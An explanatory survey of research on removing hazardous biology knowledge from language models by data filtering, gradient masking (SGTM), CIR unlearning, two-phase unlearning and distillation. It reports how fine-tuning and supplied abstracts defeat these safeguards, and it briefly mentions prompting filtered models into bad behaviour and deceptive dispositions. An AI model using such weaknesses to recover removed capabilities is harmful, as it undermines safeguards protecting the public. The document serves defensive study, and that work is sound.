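In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without texts about hazardous biology. Their filter first checks each text for words from a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. It keeps the more than 90% of texts that contain too few of these words to be flagged, and a small classifier assesses the rest. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and discards every flagged text, about 8% to 9% of the total.

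The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested the models by having them rate each answer without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models scored at chance.

The filtered models also showed substantial resistance to relearning, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology. Earlier safeguards for finished models usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that pushes a finished model's representations of harmful texts to right angles with the original ones.

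O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They think getting good training texts would be harder, since WMDP and its texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering works only if the labels separate hazardous texts from harmless ones across the whole training set before training begins. The labels also apply to whole documents, so a paper that mixes hazardous and harmless facts must be kept or removed in full.

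### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and placed a scientific abstract containing the answer before each one. The filtered models used the abstracts to answer well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such an abstract.

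The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the altered versions to the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, perhaps because even false texts made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

Filtering seems to work less well for dispositions than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful texts were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this is because a model can learn something as precise as a laboratory protocol only from the few documents that describe it, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request. Harmful dispositions can also come from data that passes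 screening, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### When the filter makes mistakes

Suppose a training set contains 100 million tokens about the target, and a filter misses 1% of them. The model still learns from the remaining one million tokens, about as much text as seven or eight novels.

Real filters also discard harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous texts, but when it does, only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. If the same rates applied to tokens, the classifier would miss 2 million of the 100 million hazardous tokens and discard about 125 million harmless ones.

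A fixed error rate may also matter more as models grow. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious texts needed to influence a model is roughly constant, whatever the model's size. Larger models train on more data, so the same percentage of errors lets more of these texts through.

### Reserving weights for the target

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to tolerate such mistakes. Developers reserve a small part of the network for the target before training, steer what the model learns from target texts into that part during training, and then set that part's weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Wybitul and colleagues later used to produce models that separate biology from other subjects to different degrees.

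Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next tokens, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight to improve the predictions. SGTM masks (sets to zero) some of the numbers in these passes, depending on the text's label.

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | Normal | Changes to all other weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
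| Labelled as harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

The backward mask keeps knowledge from labelled target texts out of the rest of the network. The forward mask makes the rest of the network learn to work without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does little harm. The 2024 version of gradient routing masked the signals passing back through the neurons, which distorted the changes to other weights and let some target knowledge into weights the developers would keep.

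Unlabelled texts can change any weight, but much of what the model learns about biology from an unlabelled article on frogs may still be stored in the reserved neurons. If those neurons already respond to biology when the model is trained on the article, they contribute to its predictions, and much of the correction is made to their weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. Even without masks, Spanish texts changed the reserved weights much more than English texts did. But the two languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in those weights. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the changes also matters.

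### How much knowledge leaks past the masks

To measure how much Spanish the model learned outside the reserved weights, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. If a filter missed the same texts, the leakage would be 100%, because the model would learn from them normally.

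Leakage in the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. At these rates, the million missed tokens in the earlier example would teach a model only as much as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens normally would. This estimate is probably optimistic for hazardous biology, which is much harder to distinguish from harmless biology than Spanish is from English.

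In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues targeted biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own topic classifier provided the labels, and many articles on other subjects, such as medicine, also contain some biology. The team compared SGTM with a narrow filter that removed only biology articles and a broad filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

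They expressed each result as a saving in computation. A figure of 95% means that a model trained normally on all the articles could match the edited model's performance on that subject with 95% less computation. A higher figure therefore means the edited model performs worse on the subject, which is desirable only for biology.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
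| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology, but it also damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects far more than the narrow filter did. Some of that loss is unavoidable because medicine includes biology. Shilov and colleagues emphasise that, at any given level of performance on neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model knew less biology than the filtered ones. SGTM's penalty for general knowledge was about 5%, though the paper gives 6% elsewhere. The filters have negative penalties there because they replaced the discarded articles with more training on other subjects.

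In a relearning test, the researchers measured how much further training on biology each model needed to match a model trained on everything. A model edited with RMU needed 50 steps, one trained without the biology articles (the narrow filter) needed 325, and the broadly filtered and SGTM models each needed 350. Part of SGTM's small lead over the narrow filter may come from its weaker general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training a narrowly filtered model early, so that its general knowledge matched the SGTM model's, the two took about equally long to relearn biology. The SGTM model regained biology faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was superficial.

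SGTM needs reliable labels for only some of the texts. In the Wikipedia test, 10% of the other articles had the "harmless" label and the rest were unlabelled. But developers have to choose the target before training, and it has to be distinctive enough for the reserved neurons to specialise in it. Ethical reasoning would be a poor target, because it appears in so many kinds of text that the reserved weights would probably absorb a lot of ordinary language.

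The method can also produce two models from one training run, one with the target knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. The settings in the table don't suit this, because the model learned biology poorly even before the deletion, with a figure of 85%. Looser masks lowered the figure before deletion to 30%, and the figure after deletion was still 88%.

### Leaving out what facts have in common

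Developers cannot reserve weights in existing models. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, instead try to make the edit itself more selective. When they used ordinary unlearning to make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris, the change to the weights also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as the target fact. Most of the change affected what the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital.

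This could explain why retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others. If an edit mainly damages the model's idea of a capital, retraining it on Spain's capital will also bring back France's. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting generally survived retraining if it happened before the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, while retraining could reverse later forgetting.

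An ordinary training step changes a weight matrix W according to two vectors. One, a, is the input to that part of the network, and the other, g, is the gradient, which describes how its output should change:

new W = W − η · g aᵀ

Here η is the step size, and g aᵀ is a matrix containing every product of a number in g and a number in a. CIR first removes from both vectors whatever is common across the forget texts. For a, it removes the component along the average input, which leaves a′, and then the components along the k directions in which the inputs vary most, p₁ to pₖ:

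a″ = a′ − sum over i of (a′ · pᵢ) pᵢ

CIR does the same for g and then calculates the change to W from what remains. Sondej and Yang removed 24 such directions from a and 36 from g. Unlike INLP and LEACE, which project directions out of the representations, CIR projects them out of only the update, so the model can still use the shared directions.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on WMDP questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer. For each question, GPT-4.1 wrote simple sentences stating the hazardous fact, and the model unlearned three of them. They then retrained the model on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, which was probably only two or three dozen questions in each field. They compared how far accuracy stayed below its original level after CIR and after circuit breaking.

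*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* reports, in the abstract published by NeurIPS, that CIR reduces accuracy 30 times as much as circuit breaking for biology and 6 times as much for cybersecurity. Another version of the paper gives 80 times and 30 times. The ratios are large mainly because circuit breaking barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, so an 80-fold advantage means that circuit breaking lowered it by less than one point. With so small a denominator, a slight change in the results can change the ratio a great deal.

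Sondej and Yang also report that CIR disrupted general performance 30 times less than circuit breaking, but that figure reflects their stopping rules. They stopped CIR when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, and let circuit breaking continue to 3%. The difference was reasonable, since no older method they tried lowered accuracy by more than one point within the 0.1% limit.

CIR's labels must isolate individual facts. Using more than three sentences per question made the results worse, probably because the later sentences were of lower quality. Wordier texts from an earlier study also caused more damage. The labels may also have to cover each language separately. The edit that weakened the fact about Paris in English was 54% as strong in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. CIR also changes only the MLPs, so it doesn't alter the embeddings that EMBER edits.

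A more basic limitation is that CIR treats common representations as irrelevant. This makes sense for removing rare facts, but Sondej and Yang point out that the representations behind tendencies such as deceptiveness are often common across texts. In those cases, CIR would leave in place the representations a developer wanted to remove.

### Repairing the closest knowledge afterwards

CIR is designed to avoid damaging what the model should retain. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows some of this damage and repairs it in a second phase. The method divides the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the target, and remote ones.

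The first phase makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its loss on remote examples at the original level. It does this with a penalty on any departure from that level, which adjusts automatically during training. This phase leaves out adjacent examples, so the model usually gets worse on them too.

The second phase trains the model on adjacent examples, but removes from each update any component that would change the loss on the forget set or on remote examples. The average loss on the forget set can stay constant even if the model relearns some of the examples. If four forgotten examples each have a loss of 4, and the losses change to 0, 0, 8 and 8, the average is still 4, but the model now gets two of the examples right again. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare the whole set of losses with the set at the end of the first phase. They sort both from smallest to largest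 and average the squared differences between matching entries. The result is 16 in this example, and they try to keep it low during the second phase.

In one test, Cheng and colleagues took a classifier that sorts photographs into 20 broad classes, such as fish, and made it forget aquarium fish. The other four kinds of fish served as the adjacent examples. DELETE is one of the earlier methods they compared. The table gives accuracy on new pictures.

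| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | All other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Two-phase method | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

The two-phase method preserved nearly all the accuracy on other fish, which DELETE had destroyed. But a classifier that had never seen an aquarium fish would probably still call many of them fish. To get aquarium fish wrong and other fish right, the edited classifier must be able to tell them apart, so it presumably still represents what makes them different. Cheng and colleagues say they aim for the lowest possible accuracy on the forget set, not for a model that behaves as if it had never seen that set.

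The repair was less complete in a test on text, where a classifier had learned to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as harmless. The method reduced the share of these sentences labelled harmless from 78.1% to 14.3%, but it also lowered the classifier's accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people from 95.5% to 85.9%. These experiments all used classifiers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a model that writes text.

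This method needs more detailed labels than any of the others, because they must separate the target from its closest neighbours and those neighbours from everything else. To remove hazardous virology, a developer would need a good collection of harmless virology, and the boundary between the two is the hardest to draw.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation can also make ordinary unlearning harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues trained a network from random initial weights (the student) to imitate an oracle, a model that had never learned Korean (the teacher). The student was slow to relearn the language. A developer who has only the full model has no such oracle, so Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that had undergone ordinary unlearning.

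The student can learn from unlabelled text, including Korean, because it copies the teacher's predictions rather than the text. If unlearning has made the teacher's predictions for Korean uninformative, the student learns little Korean from them, and it doesn't pick up knowledge that the teacher still stores but that doesn't appear in its predictions. In several cases, the students resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, but they did less well when the teacher was worse. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills to be kept and 6.8% on those to be forgotten, and that teacher's student relearned faster than the others.

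Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

The parameter β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old network to discard. A higher α slows relearning but increases the computation needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. Those labels still had to be good enough for the first step, because the student learns any target knowledge that remains in the teacher's outputs.

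The results were weaker on WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. Companies with more computing power could do better, and many already distil large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

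Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, has since come to doubt that any method that uses little compute can robustly remove a capability from a finished model. He thinks a network does not store capabilities as separate parts, so removing one means rebuilding much of the structure that supports it, and the compute required grows with the amount of structure involved. He considers heavy damage to the network necessary but not sufficient for robust removal.

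Removing facts may well take little computation even if removing a skill requires rebuilding much of a network. CIR took about two seconds of processor time per fact, and its results largely survived retraining, but Sondej and Yang used it on a few hundred separate facts, each of which they could state in a sentence. Lee and colleagues removed a language and part of arithmetic, which involve a large number of connected patterns.
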